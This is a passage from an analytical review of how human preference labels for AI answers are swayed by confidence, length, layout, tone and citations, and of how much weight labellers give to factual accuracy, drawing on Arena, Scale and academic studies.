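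Hosking's simple and complex answers offer another indirect test. Labellers missed more factual errors in the simple answers, where the gap was 20 points, than in the complex ones, where it was 14. The fluency explanation predicts this result, whereas Hosking and colleagues suspected that complex language would seem knowledgeable. But the difference comes from about four outputs in their sample. The claim that fluency makes people believe false statements in AI answers is therefore still mostly an inference from older experiments on repetition.

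According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), repetition does not raise people's later truth ratings if they rated the statements for truth when they first saw them. Asking labellers to judge accuracy while they read might offer similar protection, though the finding is about familiar statements rather than well-written ones. Most studies of the truth effect do not test whether repetition also makes people like a statement more. This matters less for preference labels, because a labeller could prefer an answer either because it seems truer or because they like it more.

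### When people know which answer is false

People in the experiments described so far might have chosen differently had they known which claims were false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) gave participants this information. They ran four experiments with 300 people in the United States, using different participants in each. Each person chose between the two ChatGPT responses in each of five pairs.

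One experiment compared an ordinary response with a version of the same text that marked true statements in bold and underlined type and false ones in crossed-out grey. Participants preferred the unmarked version in 223 of 370 choices, or 60 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 61). They may have preferred its appearance rather than not knowing about the errors, since they commented that the plain version looked neater but the marked one was convenient for checking facts.

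Another experiment used questions about recent events that ChatGPT had no information about. One response said it might not know the answer, and the other gave a confident but false answer. Although the instructions stated that the confident response contained false information, participants still preferred it in 247 of 355 choices (69.6 per cent).

The researchers then repeated both comparisons with an extra task. After each choice, the rejected response disappeared and participants had to say whether a particular sentence in the chosen response was true. If they answered wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. Participants therefore did not assess the truth before choosing, but after the first pair they could expect the question.

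With this task, the preference for the unmarked version fell to 51 per cent, which is not significantly different from an even split. The marks were now useful because they gave the answer to the coming question. The preference for confident falsehoods hardly changed, at 68.25 per cent. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since 85 per cent of the truth judgements that followed a choice of the false response were correct.

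The participants nevertheless rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something. But an admission of ignorance gives the reader little to use or enjoy, and the instructions asked participants only which response they preferred. They also had no practical need for the information, unlike a student preparing an essay. The statistical tests treated each person's five choices as independent, which probably made the results look more certain than they were.

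*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) similarly found that users may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is incorrect. Users also did not regard a system's definite answers as more accurate when it had declined other questions. If labellers react in the same way, they may prefer an incorrect answer to an admission of ignorance, and the admission will not make the model's other answers more credible to them. Users' reactions depended partly on how uncomfortable they were with leaving a question unresolved.

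Reading an AI answer may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. In one of its studies, people could answer or decline each of six questions, and one group could also consult a language model's answer. These participants weren't labelling preferences, but a labeller comparing two confident answers may be similarly reluctant to admit that they can't tell which is right.

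### Hedging a single claim

A long answer can express doubt about one claim without refusing the whole question. An account of the Thirty Years' War could state most claims plainly and say that the Battle of White Mountain took place "probably in 1622". A labeller would then know which claim to check.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how well hedges of this kind help people decide whether to accept individual contributions from an AI system. In an ideal case, where the researchers placed hedges only on contributions they knew to be wrong, acceptance of those contributions fell from 59 to 34 per cent. Acceptance of correct contributions, which had no hedges, did not change significantly.

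The results were worse when the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. It hedged 42 contributions, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57 to 41 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant, while acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56 to 62 per cent, perhaps because people took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

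If a model hedges true claims almost as often as false ones, its hedges make the answer less useful without showing where the errors are, so a labeller's dislike of hedging may be partly justified. But a preference label does not record whether the labeller objected to a misplaced hedge or to any hedge. If the correct date were 1620 and a labeller preferred answer A's plain "1622" to answer B's "probably 1620", the label would count against the answer with the right date.

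Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. But readers may perceive a different level of uncertainty from the one the model was meant to express. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ substantially in how much doubt they perceive in the same phrase, and suggests representing a hedge as a range of probabilities rather than a single average. One labeller may read "probably in 1620" as nearly certain, while another thinks the model is guessing.

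## How length, layout and tone affect the choice

The experiments on confident wording used answers researchers had produced for them. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects far more votes, and they are on ordinary answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. Nobody checks whether the winning reply was accurate, but with enough votes a statistician can estimate how much more often people choose the longer answer, or the one with more headings.

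### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site tried to explain why a small model such as GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Its post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, added a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β·Δs)

Here σ is the same curve as before, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and r_A and r_B are the scores of the two models. Δs is the difference in style between their answers, and β is how strongly that difference affects the vote. With several style features, each adds its own β·Δs term. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

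To scale each feature, the group first divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second. The group then normalised the result. The post doesn't define this step, but the usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. This makes a one-unit difference in length about as unusual as a one-unit difference in headers.

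The group fitted the formula with logistic regression, which finds the scores and style coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and the style differences between their answers. The regression can separate a model's score from the effect of its length because almost no model writes the longer answer every time. When a wordy model gives the shorter answer, the vote shows how it does without its usual advantage in length. The resulting score estimates how often the model would win if both answers matched on the four features.

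In the LMSYS regression, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A style coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers contain more lists and the list coefficient picked up part of the effect of length.

The new term changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. A version of GPT-4o stayed first overall. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. All these models are now obsolete, but the size of the changes shows how much style could affect a model's rank.

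### Tone, emoji and the size of the length effect

By April 2025 newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and Arena's team tested whether this also won votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the tone of each reply on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They then refitted the regression with these features added. The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit ahead on that feature wins, when the two models have equal scores and the answers are otherwise alike.

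| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% |

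An answer one unit ahead on length would win with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2381)) = 0.559, or about 56 per cent of the time. A unit measures the relative difference in length, so the number of words it represents varies. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, one unit is one standard deviation of that relative difference. If that standard deviation were 0.3, an invented figure, one unit would separate an answer of 650 tokens from one of 350, since the difference of 300 divided by the total of 1,000 is 0.3. An answer of 520 tokens would be only 0.07 units ahead of one of 500, and would win 50.4 per cent of the time.

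An advantage of 56 to 44 can matter on a leaderboard, where neighbouring models are often close. A coefficient of 0.2381 is worth 41 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. By comparison, the headings in answer A on the Thirty Years' War would gain it very little, at least with the average Arena voter. That average covers jokes, code and letters as well as history, and headings may matter more for some of these than others.

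Chen and colleagues also published raw win rates, in which the effect of tone looks much larger. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. But these rates aren't adjusted for model or reply length, so some of the advantage may arise because better models also write more positive replies. Very negative replies beat merely negative ones 65 per cent of the time. The team thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and vote for the one that does it properly.

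When the regression controlled for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

### How Arena ranks models now

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model, partly because it extends easily to style control, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Style control appears to be the default on the text leaderboard. The *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, an independent tracking site, labels Arena's text table of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view".

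Arena's search leaderboard ranks models that look things up on the web. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched this leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

Arena now corrects for more than style. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes it found a bias towards the answer on the left, and another towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May it added a term to correct for each. Arena now prints each model's rank beside the best and worst ranks it could have, given the confidence intervals of all the scores. That range accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for uncertainty about which features of style the formula should remove, and the 2024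 results suggest that this choice can move a model by several places.

### Length and waiting time on Scale's leaderboard

Scale AI ran a similar analysis on different users in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside a chat application. During a conversation, the application offers a second reply from another model, and the user marks one as better or rates both as good or both as bad. Most users had a degree, and about 60 per cent took part in three comparisons or fewer. Scale sells labelled data to AI companies and competes with Arena for attention, but the two agree on the effect of length.

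The reply on the left won 20 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (The figures don't add up to 100, probably because users could declare a tie.) This is a much larger effect than Arena's 56 per cent, but 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words of English, and a reply that much longer usually differs in content as well as length. The win rates are also not corrected for which models tended to write at length.

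Scale then added length, the number of formatting elements and loading time to its own Bradley–Terry model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first to fourth when Scale controlled for length alone. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone, because o3's replies were often plain text.

More surprisingly, users tended to prefer the reply that took longer to appear. Scale suggests that users associate a delay with careful thought, but acknowledges that something it did not measure might explain the pattern. Models that work on a problem for longer may sometimes give better answers, in which case correcting for loading time also removes some of the credit for quality. Claude Opus 4.1 in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before replying, fell from second to seventh under that correction alone. The formula cannot show how much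 of this fall was deserved, and the same problem arises with length.

### Formal and casual answers from one model

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by having a single model write in two styles. For *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why we dislike recordings of our own voice. ChatGPT answered each question once from a simple prompt, which produced fairly formal prose, and once with a request to be casual and engaging. The team added the casual version because labellers in early trials had sometimes chosen a human answer over an equally informative one from the model, apparently for its livelier style. Each set of four answers also included two written by people on the forum.

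Three crowdworkers rated every answer in each set for factuality, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability, and picked the one they liked best. They had ten web pages to check the answers against and spent 13 to 14 minutes on the task, much longer than most labellers get.

They chose the formal ChatGPT answer 47.1 per cent of the time, the casual one 35.9 per cent and a human answer 17 per cent. The two ChatGPT versions had almost the same average length, so length can't explain the gap. Their acceptability ratings were also close, at 2.46 and 2.36 out of 3. A forced choice can turn a small difference in rating into a fairly clear lead, so a reader who saw only the preferences might think the casual answers were much worse.

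The result also seems to conflict with Arena's, where a cheerful tone gained votes and a neutral one lost them. This may be because people who want a fact explained want a different tone from people who are chatting. The ChatGPT answers date from May 2023, and a current model's casual style may be less grating.

The team also estimated how far each rating predicted acceptability. The worst possible score for factuality lowered acceptability by about 2.05 points out of 3, the worst for amount of information by 0.74, and the worst for formality by 0.34. (The printed equation seems to swap the terms for factuality and formality, but a separate decision-tree analysis agreed with the team's reading.) This suggests that style matters much less than accuracy, though the regression may understate the effect of style because factuality here is the labellers' own rating. If a formal tone raises that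 rating, as an assertive tone seemed to do with Hosking's crowdworkers, the estimate for factuality includes some of the effect of tone.

### Citations as a cue

Models that search the web attach links to their claims, which labellers can also consider when choosing between answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes that Arena collected on such models between March and May 2025. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which gives an answer one unit ahead a 55 per cent chance of winning. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which gives a 58 per cent chance.

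A link helps the reader only if the page behind it supports the claim. The team checked citations in about 800 conversations, using a language model to split each answer into claims, match each claim with its citation, and judge whether the cited page supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Answers with more irrelevant citations did almost as well as answers with more supporting ones. The coefficients were 0.273 for irrelevant citations and 0.285 for supporting ones, which correspond to winning chances of 56.8 and 57.1 per cent.

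If answer A had linked to a general page about Bohemia to support its claim that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1622, many voters would probably have counted the link in A's favour. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with many irrelevant links may also cover more ground, and the language model may have judged some links wrongly.

Voters with more expertise seem to be less swayed by length and citation counts. *SciArena* (2025) had researchers vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. They favoured relevant citations that properly matched the text, and citation counts had a weaker effect than in Search Arena. Length also had a weaker effect, with a coefficient of 0.141.

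*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, cast by 102 researchers, and separated the effect of the number of citations from that of the variety of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. An answer that cites the same two papers fifteen times has many citations but little variety, and these voters apparently disliked that. The effects were in the same direction in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons, judged by people who had or were studying for doctorates.

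*OmniScientist* (2025) had people compare literature reviews and found that having many more citations was almost enough for a review to win the vote, even when it discussed each reference only briefly. The paper calls this a visual bias, but some voters may have reasonably preferred broader coverage, since a literature review is supposed to cover a lot of literature.

### Is a preference for style a mistake?

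Surge AI, a critic of public voting, argues that Arena's visitors skim for two seconds and then reward length, bold headers and emoji over accuracy. In one example, voters preferred an answer that said a nine-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, the preferred answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them.

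Surge sells labelling by paid workers, so it stands to gain if AI companies lose faith in free public votes. It gives no measurement to support its two-second figure and doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. A coin toss between two answers would produce about 50 per cent disagreement, so Surge's disagreement figure, taken literally, means that the votes carried no information about quality. Miroyan and colleagues found higher agreement in a small check, in which three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons and agreed with the user 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Arena's 2025 regression also doesn't support Surge's claim about emoji, since the emoji coefficient was close to zero.

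The critics have stronger evidence in the case of Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version on Arena that differed from the model it released to the public. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena later changed its policies. According to Surge, when someone asked this version the time, it replied with a bulleted list of options, bold text and emoji, but never gave the time. At least one developer therefore tuned a model for the voters, and the result could be worse for someone with a simple question.

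Defenders reply to the critics that clear layout and sufficient length are real merits. Headings suit a student who wants an overview of the Thirty Years' War, and a short answer may leave out the Peace of Westphalia. Miroyan and colleagues add that only the voter, who wrote the prompt, knows what it was meant to get. This is a strong argument for trusting voters on length and layout, where the reader's needs decide what is good, but a weak one for trusting them on dates, because someone who asks when a battle took place usually doesn't know.

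In Search Arena, the coefficient for length fell from 0.334 over all prompts to 0.156 for prompts that asked for a fact. Voters seem to want long answers mainly when the question calls for them. A general preference for longer text would not explain this drop.

The other comes from Hou's reanalysis, which measured how much of each answer's content was missing from its rival, using software that compares the meaning of texts. With this measure in the regression, one standard deviation more unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points, while extra length lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. *SciArena*'s own analysis of its votes had found that extra length raised an answer's chance of winning. The two regressions differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the researchers who voted liked longer answers for their content.

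It does not show that their content was true. The software measures difference in meaning, so it counts an invented battle as unique content, just like a real one. If answer A dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1622 and B gave no date, A's false date would add to its content score.

### Why the votes cannot settle it

Suppose that voters respond to length itself with a strength a, and to information with a strength b, and that each extra unit of length brings c units of extra information. A regression that includes length but not information will give a length coefficient of roughly

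β = a + b × c

The three cases below, with invented numbers, all produce a coefficient of 0.24, almost exactly what Arena found.

| What voters respond to | a (length itself) | b (information) | c (information per unit of length) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.24 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Information only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| They like information and dislike length | −0.12 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

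In the first case, the critics are right and style control removes a bias. In the second, no voter cares about length, and style control denies models credit for giving people more information. In the third, voters would prefer the same information in fewer words. More votes would make the 0.24 more precise but wouldn't show which case is true. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that length and quality might rise together in ways its analysis missed, such as when an answer works through a reasoning problem step by step.

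Measuring information, as Hou's team did, helps only to the extent that the measure is good. A rough measure captures part of b, and the coefficient for length still includes the rest. To separate accuracy from length, someone would have to check the claims in thousands of answers, spending several minutes on each, as Niwa's labellers did.

### A rewrite with fixed claims

An experiment could avoid the problem by keeping the claims the same and changing only the style, the reverse of Findeis's design. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and layout, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational.

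For the White Mountain example, a researcher could write one account of the war and produce four versions of it, with or without headings and with the date 1620 or 1622. The rest of the text would stay the same. Labellers would see two versions at a time, in random positions, and choose one.

Comparing the two correct versions would measure the effect of headings alone. If labellers chose the version with headings 56 per cent of the time, a difference in information could not explain it. About 540 independent votes would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of that size. Length is harder to isolate, because adding words without adding claims produces padding. A test of length would show whether labellers like padding, but would provide little evidence about longer answers that contain extra examples.

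Labellers who prefer headings when two answers are equally true are not at fault, since headings may help people find things. A researcher could test that by asking labellers questions about the war and timing their answers. To test the effect on accuracy, the researcher could ask labellers to choose between the right date and the wrong one, once with both answers in plain text and once with headings in both. If they chose correctly 77 per cent of the time with plain text, matching Findeis's labellers, but only 65 per cent of the time with headings, the headings would have made the error harder to notice. Even if both figures were 77 per cent, an answer with headings and the wrong date could still beat a plain, correct one among labellers who missed the error.

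## How much accuracy counts in an overall verdict

A labeller who finds the wrong date in answer A may still choose A, because a preference label is a verdict on the whole answer and accuracy is only one of the qualities that go into it. Researchers often describe the mixture as a weighted sum:

overall score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × ease of reading + …

Each weight, w, is the amount by which one step on that quality changes the score. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and layout a weight of 0.5. If answer B is one step ahead on accuracy and A is one step ahead on layout, A leads by 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A then has a 55 per cent chance of winning, even among labellers who all know the right date.

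Researchers can't tell from a single label how much weight the labeller gave to each quality, such as accuracy or style, but they can estimate the weights from many labels. They can use regression, as in Arena's style control, with a separate measure of each quality, or they can ask labellers for written reasons and count how often each quality comes up.

### Errors that labellers miss and errors they accept

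A low weight for accuracy can mean that labellers missed the errors, or that they saw them and cared more about something else.

Suppose labellers take a point off an answer for each factual error they notice, but notice only one error in five. On average, an error lowers the answer's score by 0.2 points. Labellers who notice every error but take off only 0.2 points for each produce the same average. A regression of scores on a complete list of the errors would therefore give errors a weight of 0.2 in both groups.

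The measured weight of accuracy in the overall verdict therefore depends on who listed the errors. If the labellers did, the list omits the errors they missed, and the weight is closer to a measure of how much they care about accuracy. If someone else did, the weight also depends on how many of the errors the labellers noticed.

### Ten types of error and one score

In their first experiment, before the one on assertiveness, Hosking and colleagues used a list of errors drawn up by other people. They collected 900 outputs for the same three kinds of task, some from four language models and some written by people. One group of crowdworkers again gave overall scores, while another marked errors by answering ten yes-or-no questions about whether the output was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, off topic, factually wrong or self-contradictory, and whether it misrepresented the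 prompt, refused a reasonable request or claimed to do things a chatbot can't.

The team then fitted a Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so sets the least useful ones to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight, which is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller ones. The weights changed little when the team left out each error type in turn.

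Labellers may have minded the four error types that received a weight of zero. These were the rarest types, and Lasso tends to discard rare errors. In the standard version of the method, the team's setting would remove an error found in 1 per cent of outputs unless it lowered the rating by about one point on the five-point scale. Few of the outputs were harmful, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of how much people mind harmful answers.

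The factuality weight has a different weakness, because crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors. In the later experiment's baseline, crowdworkers marked errors in 4.3 per cent of outputs and the authors in 20.3 per cent. If the authors' rate is correct and every crowdworker mark was right, about 17 per cent of the unmarked outputs would still contain an error, and comparing marked with unmarked outputs would recover 83 per cent of the real penalty. If half the marks were false alarms, the comparison would recover only 31 per cent. The low weight could therefore come partly from careless marking.

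The crowdworkers found factual errors harder to judge than refusals. Five people marked each of 200 pairs, and their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1 to correct for chance, was 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factuality. A refusal is obvious from the text, so the labellers who gave overall scores would have seen it too. They also had good reason to mind it, since a refusal gives the user nothing. Refusal's large weight in the overall scores could therefore reflect how easy it is to see, how much labellers mind it, or both.

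### Answers shown with the wrong prompt

Nearly all the labellers were paying attention. As a check, the team also showed some outputs with the wrong prompt, and labellers rated these below the other output in the pair more than 97 per cent of the time.

The same outputs provided a test of whether people can judge one quality separately from the rest. Suppose a labeller sees answer B under the question "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" The answer is useless as a reply to this question, but 1620 is still the correct date for the Battle of White Mountain. The labeller should mark the answer as irrelevant without changing its mark for factual accuracy. Under the instructions, a response was factually incorrect only if its facts were wrong, regardless of the prompt.

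Labellers marked outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory when they were paired with a different prompt, though changing the prompt had altered neither quality. They did not mark these outputs as more repetitive or worse formatted. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an opinion of the whole response, which then affects how they judge each type of error.

Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression changes how people judge individual qualities. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) attributes the confusion of fluency with truthfulness to this effect. In the White Mountain pair, a labeller impressed by answer A's clear headings might also rate it as accurate.

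The test has shown the effect only for bad impressions, which lowered the accuracy rating. Confusion may also explain part of the result. A summary is hard to check when the labeller can't see the article, and some labellers may have marked claims as false because they couldn't tell what the claims referred to.

A halo effect would also bias the regression. If an answer makes a poor impression on everybody, one group will give it a low score and the other will be quicker to mark factual errors in it. The scores and the error marks would then be correlated even if nobody had checked a fact. This would make the weight for factuality too large. Careless marking would make it too small, and the experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

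### The reasons that experts and crowdworkers gave

When labellers explain their choices in writing, researchers don't need a separate list of errors. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, chose the better one and explained why in a paragraph. Some pairs contained one human answer and one from GPT-3, and others contained two human answers. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and the team collected 260 judgements, paying $3.25 for each.

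The team then read 50 reasons from the experts and 50 from crowdworkers who had labelled answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 reasons and crowdworkers in 20. By the team's count, completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject.

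Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups, and equally common in each, even though experts mentioned factuality more than anything else. Experts didn't necessarily think factuality was less important, because an expert who finds both answers accurate will say so and then choose on other grounds.

The comparison between the groups is rough, because they judged different questions and answers from different models. The experts' form also had questions about completeness and about factual errors in either answer, with instructions to quote the error, explain it and give a reference if they could. For the crowdworkers, giving reasons was optional, and theirs averaged 46 words against the experts' 174. A longer explanation written in response to a question about errors will mention errors more often. Expertise probably accounts for some of the gap between 36 and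 20, but the form must account for some of it too.

Experts in the same field often chose different answers. Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Chemistry, law and computing had only one expert each, so those fields have no agreement score.

Agreement may have been highest among the historians because the answers they compared differed so much. In comparisons between a human answer and one from GPT-3, the human answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's about 85, and the historians chose the human answer 76 per cent of the time. Across all fields, always picking the longer answer would have matched 68 per cent of the experts' choices. Experts who value completeness may well end up choosing long answers.

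Xu and colleagues think the disagreements came from valuing different qualities, not from anyone doing the job badly. In one example, the question was how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to waves meeting in the ocean. One physicist rejected this answer because ocean waves are transverse, moving up and down, while sound waves are longitudinal. Another chose it because the comparison made the explanation easier to follow. The second physicist presumably knew the difference between the two kinds of wave but didn't mention it when explaining the choice, so even in this example we can't be certain that the physicist noticed the flaw and accepted it.

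More time does not remove such differences. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long research reports in sets of three, according to their own preferences. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set and agreed on 55 per cent of the preferences.

### Weights from a million forum votes

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, drew on a much larger set of preferences. They combined three existing datasets into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, then scored the answers in a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine qualities. They estimated the weights below with a logistic regression on the score differences within each pair. The last column converts each weight into the chance that an answer one unit ahead on that quality alone would win.

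| Quality | Weight | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 | 64.4% |
| Completeness | 0.407 | 60.0% |
| Conciseness | 0.175 | 54.4% |
| Use of examples | 0.121 | 53.0% |
| Fluency | 0.092 | 52.3% |
| Factuality | 0.052 | 51.3% |
| Specificity | 0.042 | 51.0% |
| Grammar | −0.038 | 49.1% |
| Relevance | −0.308 | 42.4% |

Coherence and completeness clearly have the most weight. The paper describes factuality as having a moderate influence, but its weight is about a tenth that of coherence. The paper reports converting scores to a scale from 1 to 5. If those included factuality, an answer in which every claim was true would beat one in which every claim was false only 55 per cent of the time, other things being equal. If the answers differed by one false claim in 30, as in the White Mountain pair, the accurate answer would win 50.2 per cent of the time.

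It is hard to believe that people care so little about accuracy, and the way the team obtained its data could explain the result in several other ways. About 70 per cent of the sample came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where nobody compared two answers side by side. The dataset's makers assumed that readers preferred a later comment if it had a higher score than an earlier one. But a reader can vote for a comment because it is funny or agrees with them, and may never have read the other one.

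The factuality scores are also automatic: a program called VeriScore extracted the verifiable claims and used a language model to judge them. Mistakes by such a program will usually make the regression underestimate how much accuracy matters. Language models also scored coherence, completeness and relevance, but those qualities are easier to judge from the text.

The negative weight for relevance is another reason for caution, since few people are likely to prefer answers that miss the question. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers earned high relevance scores but lost votes. Answers that scored high for coherence may also have usually scored high for relevance, so that the regression couldn't reliably separate the two effects. Together, the weights predicted 68 per cent of the preferences, about as well as the language models the team tested, but the individual weights are less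 trustworthy than that figure.

### Severe errors and small ones

In a history of a war, a wrong date is a less serious error than an explanation that gets the war's causes backwards. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) separated errors by severity in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, which analysed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, assessed both answers in each pair on 29 properties and listed their minor, moderate and severe errors. The team then estimated how strongly each property affected the votes, and did the same for the choices of 32 language models, including GPT-4-Turbo.

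The table shows how often each kind of judge would choose the answer with fewer errors of a given severity if the answers were otherwise equal, averaged over different types of request.

| Judge | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest figure for any other model | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

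Severe errors affected human voters' choices, but moderate errors made little difference and minor ones made none. Minor errors didn't affect GPT-4-Turbo's choices either. The errors came from GPT-4-Turbo's own list, so it was almost certainly able to recognise them. A more likely explanation is that small errors mattered little to its choice, though the prompt for choosing a winner did not ask it to look for errors first.

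The same circularity makes the 13-point gap on severe errors hard to interpret. GPT-4-Turbo is likely to penalise what it considers an error, while a voter may have missed the error or disagreed that it was one. No other model came close to GPT-4-Turbo's figure, and the best of them was only slightly more sensitive than the voters. Four of the authors checked the lists and agreed with 85 per cent of the errors, so the lists were reasonably good, but GPT-4-Turbo had an advantage because it wrote them.

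The weights also depended on the request. For questions that called for knowledge, human voters most favoured having fewer severe errors, followed by length. For requests for advice, they favoured rich information, length and good formatting, and the absence of minor errors was among the three properties they favoured least. They also paid little attention to whether an answer corrected a mistake in the user's question, so a student who asked why the Bohemians won at White Mountain might not favour an answer with the correction that they lost.

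The choice of dataset can matter even more. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that the more correct answer won more than half the time in all 17 preference datasets it examined. The wordier answer won 79 per cent of the time in one dataset and 27 per cent in another. The paper attributes such reversals to what each dataset's labels represent and how its makers paired the answers. A weight for length or accuracy from one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to another.

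### Whether labellers care about the errors they see

Some evidence suggests that labellers would give accuracy more weight if they saw more errors. In Hosking's first experiment, the labellers who marked errors then gave each output an overall score. Their scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores of labellers who had not looked for errors. Labellers who only gave a score put Falcon 40B first, with 3.79 against 3.76 for MPT 30B, while those who had checked for errors first put MPT ahead by 3.77 to 3.66.

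Fewer of MPT's outputs went off topic or misrepresented the prompt, but slightly more contained factual errors, so the change did not specifically favour accuracy. The check may also have worked by suggestion, since a person who has just answered a list of questions about errors may conclude that the researchers want errors to count. The same person also gave both judgements, so a halo effect could have made them more alike.

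Factuality had by far the largest effect in Kamoda's regression, which also used the labellers' own ratings of it. The labellers clearly disliked answers they believed were false, but they may have believed some answers were false because they already disliked them.

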